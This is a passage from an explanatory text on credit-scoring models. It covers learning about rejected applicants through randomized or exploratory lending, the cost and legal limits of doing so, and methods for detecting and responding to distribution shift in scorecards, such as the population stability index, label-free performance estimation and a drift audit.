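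They also find that a lender that measures its success by accuracy can appear to improve because its borrowers are worse off. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, approving and rejecting the loan are equally likely to be wrong. If the lender approves it and the applicant defaults, the default might lower their chance of repaying the next loan to 10%. Rejecting their next application would then have a 90% chance of being right.

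### Do varied applicants make exploration unnecessary?

Lending is what learning theorists call a *bandit problem*, in which a decision-maker sees only the result of the option it chose. The usual advice is to explore, sometimes choosing an option that looks worse to learn about it. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that this sacrifices one person's interests to benefit later people. They also cite two theoretical papers, by Bastani and colleagues and by Kannan and colleagues, that identify conditions under which a learner can always choose what looks best and still learn enough.

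The idea is that varied applicants provide the experiment themselves. Suppose having a steady job lowers the risk of default by ten percentage points, and so does having a long credit history:

| Steady job | Long history | True default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Yes | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| No | No | 30% |

A lender that accepts risks up to 20% approves the first three kinds of applicant. By comparing them, it learns that each feature lowers the risk by ten percentage points. It can then correctly predict a 30% risk for applicants with neither, and rightly reject them, without having lent to any of them.

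Retraining on these outcomes works only if the approved applicants vary enough. With a cutoff of 15%, the lender would approve only people with both a steady job and a long history, so it would learn nothing about the effect of either. Applicants with no credit file are even harder to learn about, because most of the features that could vary are missing.

The effects also have to add up the way the model assumes. Chouldechova and Roth stress that the results apply only when the learner uses a linear rule and the data really are linear. Suppose the true default rate for people with neither a steady job nor a long history is 18%, perhaps because many of them are students with family support. A lender that rejects anyone with a predicted default rate above 20% would still predict 30% for these applicants from its other loans and keep rejecting them.

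## What does it cost to learn by approving applicants the model would reject?

A lender that predicts a 30% default rate for people who would default at 18% can correct the mistake by lending to some of them. If it chooses which rejected applicants to approve by lottery, the choice doesn't depend on how likely they are to repay, so their default rate is a fair estimate for everyone it rejects. The lender doesn't have to assume anything about loan officers' hunches, the shape of the risk curve below its cutoff, or loans from competitors. But it has to make loans on which it expects to lose money, and some of the borrowers will default.

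### The price of a random sample

Suppose a lender approves 1,000 randomly chosen rejected applicants for $500 each. It loses $400 on each default and earns $75 on each loan repaid. If 40% default, the sample costs $115,000:

| Outcome | Loans | Result per loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 400 | −$400 | −$160,000 |
| Repayment | 600 | +$75 | +$45,000 |
| All | 1,000 | −$115 | −$115,000 |

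The margin of error on the default rate, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000) ≈ 0.03

or 3 percentage points either way. For the earlier lender that approved 60% of applicants, such a sample would narrow the worst-case range of 3% to 43% to 0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 40% = 19%, give or take about 1.2 points.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many loans and costs $460,000. A sample of 250 loans costs about $29,000 but widens the margin to 6 points.

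The lender breaks even at a default rate of 75/475, or 15.8%, so an average of 40% mostly confirms that it was right to reject these people. To earn the money back through new lending, it has to find a group of applicants worth approving. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 borrowers share some recorded feature and only 10 of them default. Loans to such people would earn $27.50 each on average, so the lender would need to make about 4,200 of them to recover the $115,000. With only 100 loans, the 10% estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true default rate could be 16%, which would be slightly unprofitable. The sample can also be worth its cost as a way to test the lender's models. Researchers used such a sample at Monedo to discover the large errors in the usual test.

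### Second chances in South Africa

For *Expanding Credit Access* (2008), the economists Karlan and Zinman persuaded a large South African lender to reconsider a random selection of the applicants it had rejected. The lender's managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. The lender made small four-month loans at an annual rate of about 200%, and the median loan in the experiment was $127, or 40% of the borrower's gross monthly income.

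About 3,000 new customers applied at eight branches between September and November 2004. Staff approved 1,405 of them in the usual way. They judged another 705 clearly unsuitable, for reasons such as suspected fraud or too much debt, and the experiment excluded them. The remaining 787 were marginal rejections. A computer program randomly selected 325 of these for approval, giving people with better credit scores a 50% chance and the rest a 25% chance. The applicants didn't know that chance was involved.

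Staff approved only 53% of the 325 applicants they were instructed to approve, partly because their pay depended on how loans performed. The 172 people who got loans were therefore the ones staff considered safest, and their repayment rate isn't a fair estimate of the rate for all marginal applicants. About 49 of them had not repaid in full by May 2005. Without assumptions about the 153 whom staff still turned away, the share of the 325 who would have failed to repay could be anywhere from 15% to 62%.

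Karlan and Zinman compare the 172 loans with the ones staff had approved at once:

| | Reconsidered | Approved as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 172 | 1,405 |
| Repaid in full by May 2005 | 71.5% | 76.4% |
| Average profit after staff costs | $32 | $45 |

The lender made about $5,500 on the roughly $28,000 it lent in the experiment, largely because its interest rate was high. A borrower who took 1,000 rand owed 1,470, so the lender could recover the money it lent even if 32% of borrowers repaid nothing. A lender charging ordinary rates can't expect to break even on such an experiment. The paper and the research network J-PAL both describe the reconsidered loans as substantially less profitable than the others, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five if there were no real difference. The lender never applied the results because a bank holding company took it over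 first.

The effects on applicants are easier to interpret than the repayment figures. Surveyors reached 80% of the 787 households six to twelve months later. The researchers compared everyone the program had selected for approval with everyone it had not, regardless of what staff then decided. People selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job and 6 points less likely to report hunger in the household. They also reported more stress, though that difference could be due to chance. A year later they were 7 points more likely to have a credit score, and among people with a score, scores were about the same in both groups. Since only about half of those selected got a loan, the effects on actual borrowers were probably about twice as large.

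The average effect was good, even at 200% interest. But that average includes both people who repaid and people who didn't, and the experiment can't separate the effects on the two groups because nobody knows which members of the comparison group would have defaulted.

### Choosing whom to explore

The simplest ongoing policy is to approve a fixed random share of the people the model rejects. In Scarone and Baeza-Yates's experiments, 2% to 5% was enough to expose a model's blind spots. Approving every fiftieth rejected applicant can replace the random draw, as long as the order of applications is unrelated to repayment and staff can't rearrange it.

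Approving a fixed share of all rejected applicants includes those far below the cutoff at the same rate as borderline cases. Suppose a lender rejects 1,000 people just below its cutoff, 20% of whom would default, and 1,000 far below it, 60% of whom would. At the prices above, it loses an average of $20 per loan to the first group and $210 per loan to the second. Approving 5% of each group means 100 loans and an expected loss of $11,500. Approving 9% of the first group and 1% of the second produces the same number of loans but reduces the expected loss to $3,900. The lender learns less about people far below the cutoff, but it is unlikely to want to lend to them anyway.

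*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule of this kind, but first simulates lending without one, using FICO scores. A new bank needs 70% of its loans repaid. It lends only above some starting score, fits a model to 10,000 scores with known repayment, and uses the model to choose a new cutoff. When the starting cutoff was 650 or higher, the resulting decisions were essentially useless, and collecting more data didn't help.

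Their "semi-logistic" rule calculates a weighted sum of an applicant's features, a, and approves everyone for whom a is zero or more. Below zero, the chance of approval is 1 / (1 + e^(−a)), so it falls with distance from the cutoff but never reaches zero:

| a | Chance of approval | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 100% | 1 |
| −1 | 27% | 3.7 |
| −2 | 12% | 8.4 |
| −3 | 5% | 21 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 149 |

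The last column shows the weights, which are 1 divided by the chance of approval, as in augmentation. Here the lender knows them exactly because it sets the chances. Far below the cutoff, the weights are so large that one unexpected repayment can change the estimates substantially.

After each round, the method adjusts the rule in small steps to raise its estimated profit. Kilbertus and colleagues tested it on synthetic data and on records of criminal defendants in Florida, where the decision was whether to release someone. The strict cutoff did slightly better at first, but after about 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring rules had the higher total payoff, including losses from exploration. The researchers treated the Florida records as complete, although earlier court decisions had probably determined which outcomes were recorded.

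### Favoring applicants the lender knows little about

Besides distance from the cutoff, many bandit methods consider how uncertain a prediction is when judging where a loan would be informative. Suppose two kinds of applicant both have a recorded default rate of 25%, which is too high to be profitable, but the first kind's rate comes from 400 loans and the second's from 20. By a rough formula, the true rate is probably at least 21% for the first kind but could be as low as 6% for the second. A lender following an *upper confidence bound* rule judges each kind by its lowest plausible default rate, so it would reject the first and lend to the second.

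If the second kind really does default 25% of the time, the lowest plausible default rate rises above the break-even point after about 85 loans in all, and lending stops. The 65 additional loans would cost about $2,800. If the original 20 borrowers were unlucky, lending continues. This rule would keep lending open to most of the safe groups that a lender would otherwise shut out after four defaults in 20 loans.

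Uncertainty is easy to calculate for a simple default rate but hard for a neural network. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, avoid calculating it. Their algorithm, PLOT, tests whether one made-up repayment would change the model's mind. It approves everyone in the first batch of applicants and then repeats these steps for each new batch:

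1. It trains an ordinary model on everyone approved so far, using their real outcomes.
2. It finds the new applicants this model would reject and picks a random fraction of them.
3. It makes a copy of the model and trains it further, with the picked applicants added to the data as if they had repaid.
4. It approves every applicant in the batch to whom the copy gives at least a 50% chance of repaying.
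5. It records the real outcomes of those it approved and discards the made-up ones.

Suppose an applicant resembles three past borrowers, two of whom defaulted. Adding one imaginary repayment raises the repayment rate from one in three to two in four, which is just enough for approval. If the applicant resembles 300 past borrowers, 200 of whom defaulted, the same addition raises it only from 33.3% to 33.6%, and the algorithm rejects them. Wrongly approved applicants soon default, and these real defaults outweigh the imaginary repayments.

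Despite its title, the paper tests PLOT on three tasks that don't involve loans. They were to identify people with high incomes in census data, customers who responded to a bank's marketing, and images of the digit 5. PLOT matched or beat the alternatives, and it was three to five times as likely to reverse a wrong rejection as a correct one. The setup was easier than lending because outcomes arrived immediately and a good approval earned as much as a bad one lost. The lender above loses more than five times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment. The paper's mathematical guarantee applies only if no applicant's chance of repaying is close to 50%, and the experiments used different settings from the proof.

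Three of the same researchers later helped test PLOT more thoroughly. In *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret*, Gal, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran each method 25 times, with five ways of drawing the batches instead of the earlier paper's one, and added two credit datasets. Across the digit images and one of the credit datasets, PLOT on average only tied with NeuralUCB, an existing method that adds an uncertainty bonus to a neural network's predictions. PLOT also approved too many bad cases, especially early on.

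An improved version, AdOpt, replaces the random choice in step 2 with a second model, trained to ignore differences between past approvals and current applicants. On the census data, this second model found 83% of the good cases, compared with 59% for the ordinary model, but only 31% of its picks were good, compared with 78% of the ordinary model's. AdOpt therefore uses the second model only to suggest candidates and leaves the decision to the PLOT procedure. It made significantly fewer costly mistakes than PLOT on all four datasets. These tests still revealed outcomes immediately, and they could include only people with recorded outcomes.

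### Evidence from job applications

A company choosing whom to interview has the same problem as a lender, since it never learns whether the people it rejects would have been good hires. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

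The researchers trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017 and had them choose among later applicants. One ranked people by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of hire + 1.96 × bonus

The bonus is larger for applicants whose features differ from the average, especially in ways that were rare in the model's training data.

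| Chosen by | Black or Hispanic | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model without exploration | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

Exploration lowered hires by about five percentage points compared with the other model, but both models did much better than the recruiters. The last column depends on people who never had an interview, so Li and colleagues checked it in three ways.

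The first comparison included only applicants who had been interviewed. Among them, people with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired, while people whom recruiters would typically favor were not. This comparison avoids guessing at missing outcomes but doesn't cover the people recruiters had screened out.

To estimate results for everyone the models chose, including people who were never interviewed, they reweighted the interviewed applicants to resemble that group. This reweighting produced the 32% and 27% in the table, and it is valid only if outcomes were missing at random. That assumption is more believable here than for a loan officer's decisions, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that isn't in the data.

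Finally, they used the random assignment of applicants to strict or lenient recruiters. Applicants picked by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those picked by lenient ones, so there was no sign that strict recruiters spotted hidden quality. Among people who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, those with high exploration scores were hired more often than those with low scores and were more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

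In all three checks, the models chose better than the recruiters. The checks are weaker evidence about exploration, because the model's choices didn't determine who was interviewed. The model could learn from selecting an applicant only if a recruiter had also selected that person. If it picked 50 theater majors and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from those five. Another limitation is that the measure of success was the company's own hiring decision, which may reflect its managers' preferences.

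### Who bears the cost

A failed exploratory interview takes up a candidate's afternoon, but a borrower who defaults on an exploratory loan is left with a debt, calls from collectors and a damaged credit record. If a repaid loan adds 50 points to a credit score and a default subtracts 100, as in the earlier example, the 1,000 random approvals would lower the borrowers' scores by 10 points on average. The 600 who repay would benefit from a chance they would not otherwise have had, but the 400 who default would be left worse off.

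The South African results are somewhat reassuring, but those borrowers had already passed two rounds of screening by staff. They also didn't know about the experiment. A lender could tell applicants that its model predicts they are likely to default, but this would probably change who accepts. It could also make the loans smaller or forgive part of the debt after a default, but then it would learn less about how people repay ordinary loans.

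Favoring unusual applicants can also concentrate trial loans in one group. If a lender has little data on recent immigrants and favors applicants its model is unsure about, it will give immigrants more of the trial loans. They get more access to credit, and also more of the defaults if the lender's doubts are justified. Choosing applicants by lottery spreads the credit and the defaults more evenly, but the lender takes longer to learn about small groups.

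Competitors share the benefits without paying. Once a borrower repays and the lender reports it, other lenders can see the record and make a better offer. If all 600 people who repaid took another loan and 10% of those loans defaulted, the lender would earn $16,500. It would need about seven such rounds to recover the $115,000, or about fourteen if half of the borrowers left for competitors. Each lender therefore has a reason to wait for another to lend to these applicants first, even when lenders as a whole would gain.

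### What the law allows

General lending rules apply to random approvals too. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A lottery that ignores these characteristics treats everyone alike, but an uncertainty bonus based on race would not. The hiring study gives some indication of the effect of leaving them out. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of those selected fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share. An exploration rule can also affect groups unequally without using these characteristics. Whether unequal effects alone can violate the Act is disputed, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed an interpretation under which they cannot.

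The Act also entitles rejected applicants to the specific main reasons for the decision. For applicants who lost the draw, those reasons would still have to include whatever lowered their scores, because only people with low scores had to go through the draw.

US affordability rules vary by product. Mortgage lenders must make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that the borrower can repay, and credit card issuers must consider whether the customer can afford the minimum payments. No general federal rule like this covers ordinary unsecured personal loans, although state laws may. A card issuer or mortgage lender would therefore have to limit a lottery to applicants who pass the affordability check.

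The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, is stricter. It allows a lender to grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. A lottery among all rejected applicants would be hard to defend under this rule, because it would include people the lender expects to default. A lottery limited to rejected applicants who are more likely than not to repay might be possible. It could include someone with a 25% predicted risk of default, who is still too risky to be profitable for the lender in the example. But the directive sets no percentage for "likely", so a lender that relied on this interpretation would be taking a legal risk.

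### Where exploration gives no answer

A group that makes up 1% of rejected applicants would get about 10 of the 1,000 random loans, so the estimate of its default rate would have a margin of error of about 30 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points through a lottery among all rejected applicants would take 100,000 loans and cost $11.5 million. The lender could instead hold a separate lottery for the group, but 1,000 of its members would have to apply.

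Slow outcomes cause a different problem. The South African loans lasted four months, so the lender had most of its results within eight. If a default takes a year to show, a lender using a bandit method can keep approving applicants from an uncertain group because no results have arrived. With 100 applications a month from the uncertain group in the earlier example, the lender would make 1,200 loans before the first results, not 65, and lose about $52,500. Limiting the number of unresolved trial loans would prevent this, but it wouldn't bring the results any sooner, and for a mortgage the economy may have changed by the time they arrive.

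A lottery among applicants can't include people who never apply. A lender could mail offers to a random sample of adults, but it would see repayment only from those who accepted, and people who respond to an unexpected loan offer may need money more urgently than those who ignore it. If the lender took the addresses from credit bureau files, it would miss credit-invisible people.

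## How can a lender tell that its model has stopped fitting its applicants?

Lending to a random sample of rejected applicants shows how well a model fits the people who applied during the sampling period. By the time those loans have run for a year, different people may be applying, or the same kinds of people may be repaying differently. For an earlier warning, lenders watch the features of new applicants, which they have on the day of the application, while they wait for repayments.

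### The population stability index

The usual tool is the *population stability index*. A lender sorts the applicants it used to build its model into bands by score and notes the share in each band. Later it compares the shares among new applicants with these expected shares:

index = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

A band adds nothing to the total if its share is unchanged, and a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* reports that, by convention, a total below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change.

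Suppose the shares of low-, medium- and high-risk applicants move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is

(−0.10) × ln(0.40/0.50) + 0 + 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063

which is below the first alarm level. Now suppose instead that the mix of applicants stays the same but the default rate doubles in every band:

| | Shares of applicants | Default rates by band | Overall default rate | Index |
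|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the lender built the model | 50 / 30 / 20% | 2 / 8 / 20% | 7.4% | |
| Mix of applicants changes | 40 / 30 / 30% | 2 / 8 / 20% | 9.2% | 0.063 |
| Default doubles in every band | 50 / 30 / 20% | 4 / 16 / 40% | 14.8% | 0 |

The shift in mix raises defaults by about a quarter but does not count as a substantial change on the index. The doubling does not affect the index. The lender that replaced its loan officer with a model would also have seen an index of zero, because the same kinds of people kept applying.

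No test that uses only the recorded features, x, can detect a pure concept shift better than chance. Because P(x) is the same before and after such a shift, the test raises an alarm equally often in both periods. A test that gives false alarms 5% of the time will therefore detect the shift 5% of the time, however far the default rate has risen and however many people have applied.

### What tests on features can find

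Covariate shift does change the features, but it is hard to decide how much change matters. The usual thresholds for the index ignore the number of applicants. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of new applicants roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bands. With ten bands and 100 new applicants, chance alone therefore puts the index above 0.1 about one time in three. The index also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the two periods.

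Formal *two-sample tests*, which assess whether two sets of data could come from the same population, take the number of applicants into account but have the opposite problem. When there are many applicants, they can flag differences too small to matter in practice. The review gives the example of a scorecard built on 100,000 people, half of them men. If 50.5% of the next 100,000 are men, the widely used Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, with a p-value of 0.15%, though few lenders would rebuild a scorecard over such a small change. A large South African bank can easily score more than 10,000 people a month for a new product, so its tests will often flag such differences.

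The review proposes a measure that doesn't depend on the number of people. It divides the size of the change in each band's share by √(q × (1 − q)), where q is the expected share, and averages the results with q as the weight. The half-point change in the share of men gives 0.01, far below the suggested threshold of 0.1. The move from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 gives 0.15, which is above the threshold, although the population stability index doesn't flag this change. The thresholds for both measures are rules of thumb, and neither accounts for what the change would cost the lender.

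Checking features one at a time can miss a change in how they combine. Suppose half of applicants have a steady job and half have a long credit history, both before and after:

| Steady job | Long history | Old applicants | New applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 10% |
| Yes | No | 10% | 40% |
| No | Yes | 10% | 40% |
| No | No | 40% | 10% |

The index for each feature is zero. To find such changes, a lender can pool old and new applicants and train a classifier to tell them apart. If its AUC on applicants held out of training is close to 0.5, the two groups look alike. Here the classifier would rate applicants with exactly one of the two features as probably new, and its AUC would be 0.80. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* is about this kind of classifier. The method works best if the lender first removes fields that differ for trivial reasons,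 such as the application date or a question that appears only on the new form.

### Changed applicants or changed records

Features can also change when the applicants have not. If a new lender enters the market and looks up everybody's credit file, each person gains an inquiry. A scorecard that treats more than two recent inquiries as a danger sign will mark down people who are no riskier than before. A fault in the lender's own software, such as a failed link to bank-account data that sets incomes to zero, can have a similar effect.

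Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how much the cause matters. They used a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel, and simulated a real fall in activity, a failed data link that recorded half the customers as inactive, and both together. They then estimated the model's performance without using the new outcomes. One method gives more weight to past customers who resemble current ones, which assumes that only the mix of customers has changed. The other pairs each current customer with a past one and borrows that customer's outcome, which assumes that only the records have changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall:

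| What happened | Assume no change | Reweight past customers | Borrow past outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The data link failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held and did worse than no method when it didn't. When the data pipeline had faults and the customers had also changed, assuming that nothing had happened gave the smallest error. Leest and colleagues propose logging the pipeline's faults, reproducing them in old data with known outcomes, and only then adjusting for the change in customers. In their experiments, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates. It also let them estimate how much accuracy fixing each fault would restore, which is useful because the size of a fault is a poor guide to the harm it does. Their method can only reproduce faults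 that the pipeline records.

### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence. For a model that predicts either default or repayment, confidence is the larger of the two probabilities, so a predicted default risk of 8% means 92% confidence that the person will repay. If the probabilities are well calibrated, average confidence equals the share of correct predictions.

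Many models are overconfident, so researchers first correct the confidence using cases with known outcomes. *Temperature scaling* divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, and 99% confidence becomes 91%. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes two ways to estimate accuracy on new data. *Difference of confidence* estimates that accuracy has fallen by as much as average confidence has. *Average thresholded confidence* sets a minimum confidence and counts every prediction above it as correct. If the model was correct for 85% of past borrowers, the lender sets the minimum so that 85% of the predictions for past borrowers are above it. If only 78% of the predictions for new applicants are above it, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

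All these methods assume that predictions made with a given level of confidence are correct as often for new applicants as they were for old ones. In the three-band example, no band has a default rate above 50%, so the model predicts repayment for everyone, with an average confidence of 92.6%. After defaults double, average confidence is still 92.6%, but only 85.2% of the predictions are correct.

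The example also shows why accuracy is a poor target for lenders, since a model that never predicts default can have high accuracy. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) correct the confidence separately for each class, which lets them also estimate measures such as recall and AUC. They combined several confidence measures into a tool called MOVAL and tested it in 6,572 settings across six tasks. In real-world classification, it reduced the estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods. But the tests used photographs and medical images, and mainly covered changes in how a camera or scanner had produced them. Unlike a different scanner, which changes the image but not the patient's disease, a recession can change whether an applicant repays without changing the applicant's file.

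Other recent papers also report large gains. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) performed 30% to 70% better than the methods it was compared with, especially when the shift did the most damage. A model's biases grow under shift and make its outputs less informative, so *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the model's predictions with those of an outside model trained on much broader data, then measures how well the original model agrees with the combination. This helps only if the outside model doesn't make the same mistakes. After the pandemic, a lender that checked its scorecard against a bureau score might have found that the two agreed closely when both were too optimistic.

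Disagreement among a lender's own models can also be a warning. If several models fit past borrowers equally well but give very different predictions for new applicants, the past loans don't show which model is right. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses this disagreement to flag harmful shifts without reacting to every harmless change in the data. The method can reveal unfamiliar kinds of applicants, but not a change in how familiar ones repay, because the models' predictions for them will still agree.

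A lender can also detect a rise in default from applicants' features if it assumes that defaulters still look like earlier defaulters, and repayers like earlier repayers. Suppose 60% of defaulters and 20% of repayers have a late phone bill, and these shares stay fixed. If 24% of all applicants have one, 10% of applicants would default. If 28% have one, 20% would default. The calculation is the same as for a shadow variable, but the assumption is different. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) relaxes this assumption by letting a few features change together with the default rate, as long as the other features keep their old relationship to those features and to default. If people with unchanged files start defaulting more often, the assumption fails and the estimate stays at 10%. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects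 of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) acknowledges that estimating performance without outcomes is feasible only with additional constraints.

### Using outcomes that arrive late

Early missed payments give a lender evidence about repayment long before a loan counts as a default. Suppose 3% of a lender's borrowers normally miss their first payment, so it expects 12 to do so among the 400 loans it makes in January. If 36 miss it, chance is very unlikely to be the reason. The lender that dropped its loan officer could have had this warning by the end of February, after about 800 loans and long before the January loans were a year old. A missed first payment is weaker evidence than a default, because some people miss it through a mix-up with their bank and others never intended to repay.

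A lender also has to compare loans of the same age. Suppose half its loans are older than six months, and 6% of those have defaulted, compared with 2% of the newer ones, so the overall rate is 4%. If the lender expands until three-quarters of its loans are newer ones, the overall rate falls to 3.75% even if the rates for both ages rise by a quarter, to 7.5% and 2.5%. Lenders therefore group loans into *vintages* by month of issue and compare, say, the March and June vintages six months after issue.

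Frequent checks create false alarms. A lender that runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on separate data every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. Suppose the expected default rate is 10% and the lender wants to know if it has risen to 20%. It starts with a total of 1 and updates it after each loan:

- After a default, it multiplies the total by 0.20/0.10, or 2.
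- After a repayment, it multiplies the total by 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89.
- It raises the alarm if the total reaches 20.

If each new loan has at most a 10% chance of default, the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the lender checks it. The alarm typically goes off after about 70 loans if the true default rate is 20%, and after about 25 if it is 30%.

Most of the delay therefore comes from waiting for outcomes. The lender can't shorten it by counting defaults as they occur, because it can confirm repayments only at the end of the period, so the early results would all be defaults. It could instead apply the same test to first payments, since it knows within weeks whether each borrower has made one.

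### The pandemic and Upstart

Borrowers' early payment records are a useful warning only if a missed payment still means what it used to. In March 2020, the CARES Act required US lenders that granted payment relief to keep reporting an account as current if the borrower had been up to date before. The government also paused payments on most federal student loans until fall 2023. People who would otherwise have fallen behind kept clean records, and aid payments helped others pay down debt.

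Suppose this moves 10% of all applicants from the medium-risk band to the low-risk one, and another 5% from high to medium, but their underlying risk stays the same:

| | Shares of applicants | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before relief | 50 / 30 / 20% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| After relief | 60 / 25 / 15% | 6.2% | 7.4% |

The stability index is only 0.042, and the change it measures looks like an improvement, so a lender might respond by approving more people. That is roughly what happened in 2021, when US lenders made loans that were riskier than expected from the borrowers' scores.

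Upstart, a US platform, uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans for banks and investors. Loans it arranged in 2021 also defaulted more often than its model had predicted, as government aid ended and prices rose. Upstart later began publishing an index of how much the economy raises or lowers losses on its loans. A value of 1.0 is the long-run norm, and 1.5 means losses are 50% higher. The index can help investors reprice loans quickly, but calculating it requires judging which losses come from the economy and which from choosing the wrong borrowers.

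### An audit of what kind of shift occurred

Once outcomes are available, a lender can investigate why its model's predictions went wrong. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, from September 2026, sets out a series of tests for this. The researchers fixed the thresholds and the rules for interpreting the results in advance, so that they couldn't tailor their explanation to the results. They trained three kinds of model on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 from 2016. Between those years, the default rate in the data rose from 15.6% to 23.3%.

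| Test | Result for 2016 loans | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUC compared with held-out 2013 loans | None; AUC 0.62–0.66 | Stable if below 0.02 |
| AUC gain from training on 2016 loans instead | 0.008–0.016 | Small if below 0.02 |
| Average gap between predicted and actual default rates | 7.1–8.1 points | Poor if above 5 |
| The same gap after one correction for everyone | 0.5–2.9 points | Fixed if halved and at most 5 |
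| Change in how single numeric features relate to default | 2.5 times random variation | Low up to 2, high from 3 |

The old models ranked borrowers as well as before, and training on newer loans would have helped little. The main problem was that their predicted probabilities of default were too low, and the researchers corrected most of this by multiplying every borrower's odds of default by the same factor. A factor of about 1.64, for instance, raises a predicted risk of 15.6% to 23.3% and one of 10% to 15.4%.

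To find out what the tests could miss, the researchers altered the relationship between features and default in a copy of the 2016 data. The tests clearly detected only the largest alteration, which changed 9.2% of the outcomes, and only for one of the three kinds of model. Alterations to 1.5% and 4.6% of outcomes didn't stand out. A smaller concept shift could therefore have gone undetected. The models were also weak, with an AUC of around 0.65, and a subtle change in a weak relationship is hard to detect.

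Some of the rise in the default rate might not be real either. The dataset includes only loans that had already ended in repayment or default. Suppose that out of 100 three-year loans, five default and ten are repaid early each year. After two years, 10 have defaulted and 20 have been repaid, so the default rate among finished loans is 33%, although only 15% of all the loans will eventually default. Newer loans are more prone to this error. The dataset doesn't include the length of each loan or the date the outcomes were recorded, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the error had affected their figures.

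The audit covers only funded loans, so a lender would need a random sample, or a rougher method such as Bayesian evaluation, to check how well the models fit rejected applicants.

### Recalibrate, retrain or stop scoring

The right response depends on the cause. If a data feed has broken, the lender should repair it and rescore the affected applicants. Retraining on the faulty records would fit the model to values that will change again after the repair.

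If the model still ranks people well but its probabilities are wrong, recalibrating it takes less work than building a new one. With the factor of 1.64, a lender that accepts default risks up to 10% would start rejecting anyone whose risk the old model put above about 6.3%. But a lender needs recent outcomes to choose the factor. The audit used the 2016 default rate, which nobody knew when LendingClub was making those loans. A factor estimated from approved borrowers may also be wrong for the people the lender rejects.

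Retraining makes sense if a model trained on recent loans ranks borrowers clearly better than the old one. The lender needs enough recent defaults to tell, and at a default rate of 7.4%, 2,000 loans include only about 150. It also has to judge whether the new conditions will last. A model trained on loans from months of payment relief would learn how people repay when the government is helping them.

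Recalibrating or retraining the model does not supply the missing evidence about applicants unlike anyone the lender has approved. The lender can refuse to score these applicants, for example when it has made fewer than some minimum number of loans to similar people. This follows from the need for overlap between applicants and past borrowers, and it keeps a guess from being treated as a prediction. But for people with little or no credit history, a missing score often has the same result as a bad one. Refusing to score them is useful to them only if it leads to another way of assessing them, such as a review by a loan officer or a small trial loan.

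A loan officer can ask for pay slips or find out why an account was closed. But the officer may have no better evidence than the model about how these applicants repay. The officer should therefore record the reasons for each decision so that the next model can use them.

The audit also suggests how a lender could respond to its results. The responses range from routine monitoring when everything is stable to retraining or escalation when recalibration fails and a newly trained model does much better. The researchers describe these suggestions as conceptual guidance and haven't tested them.

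### What US supervisors expect

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring whether the model still works as products, clients and market conditions change. When performance differs meaningfully from expectations, banks "generally consider" adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued with two other bank regulators on April 17 to replace guidance from 2011, does not require banks to use any particular test.

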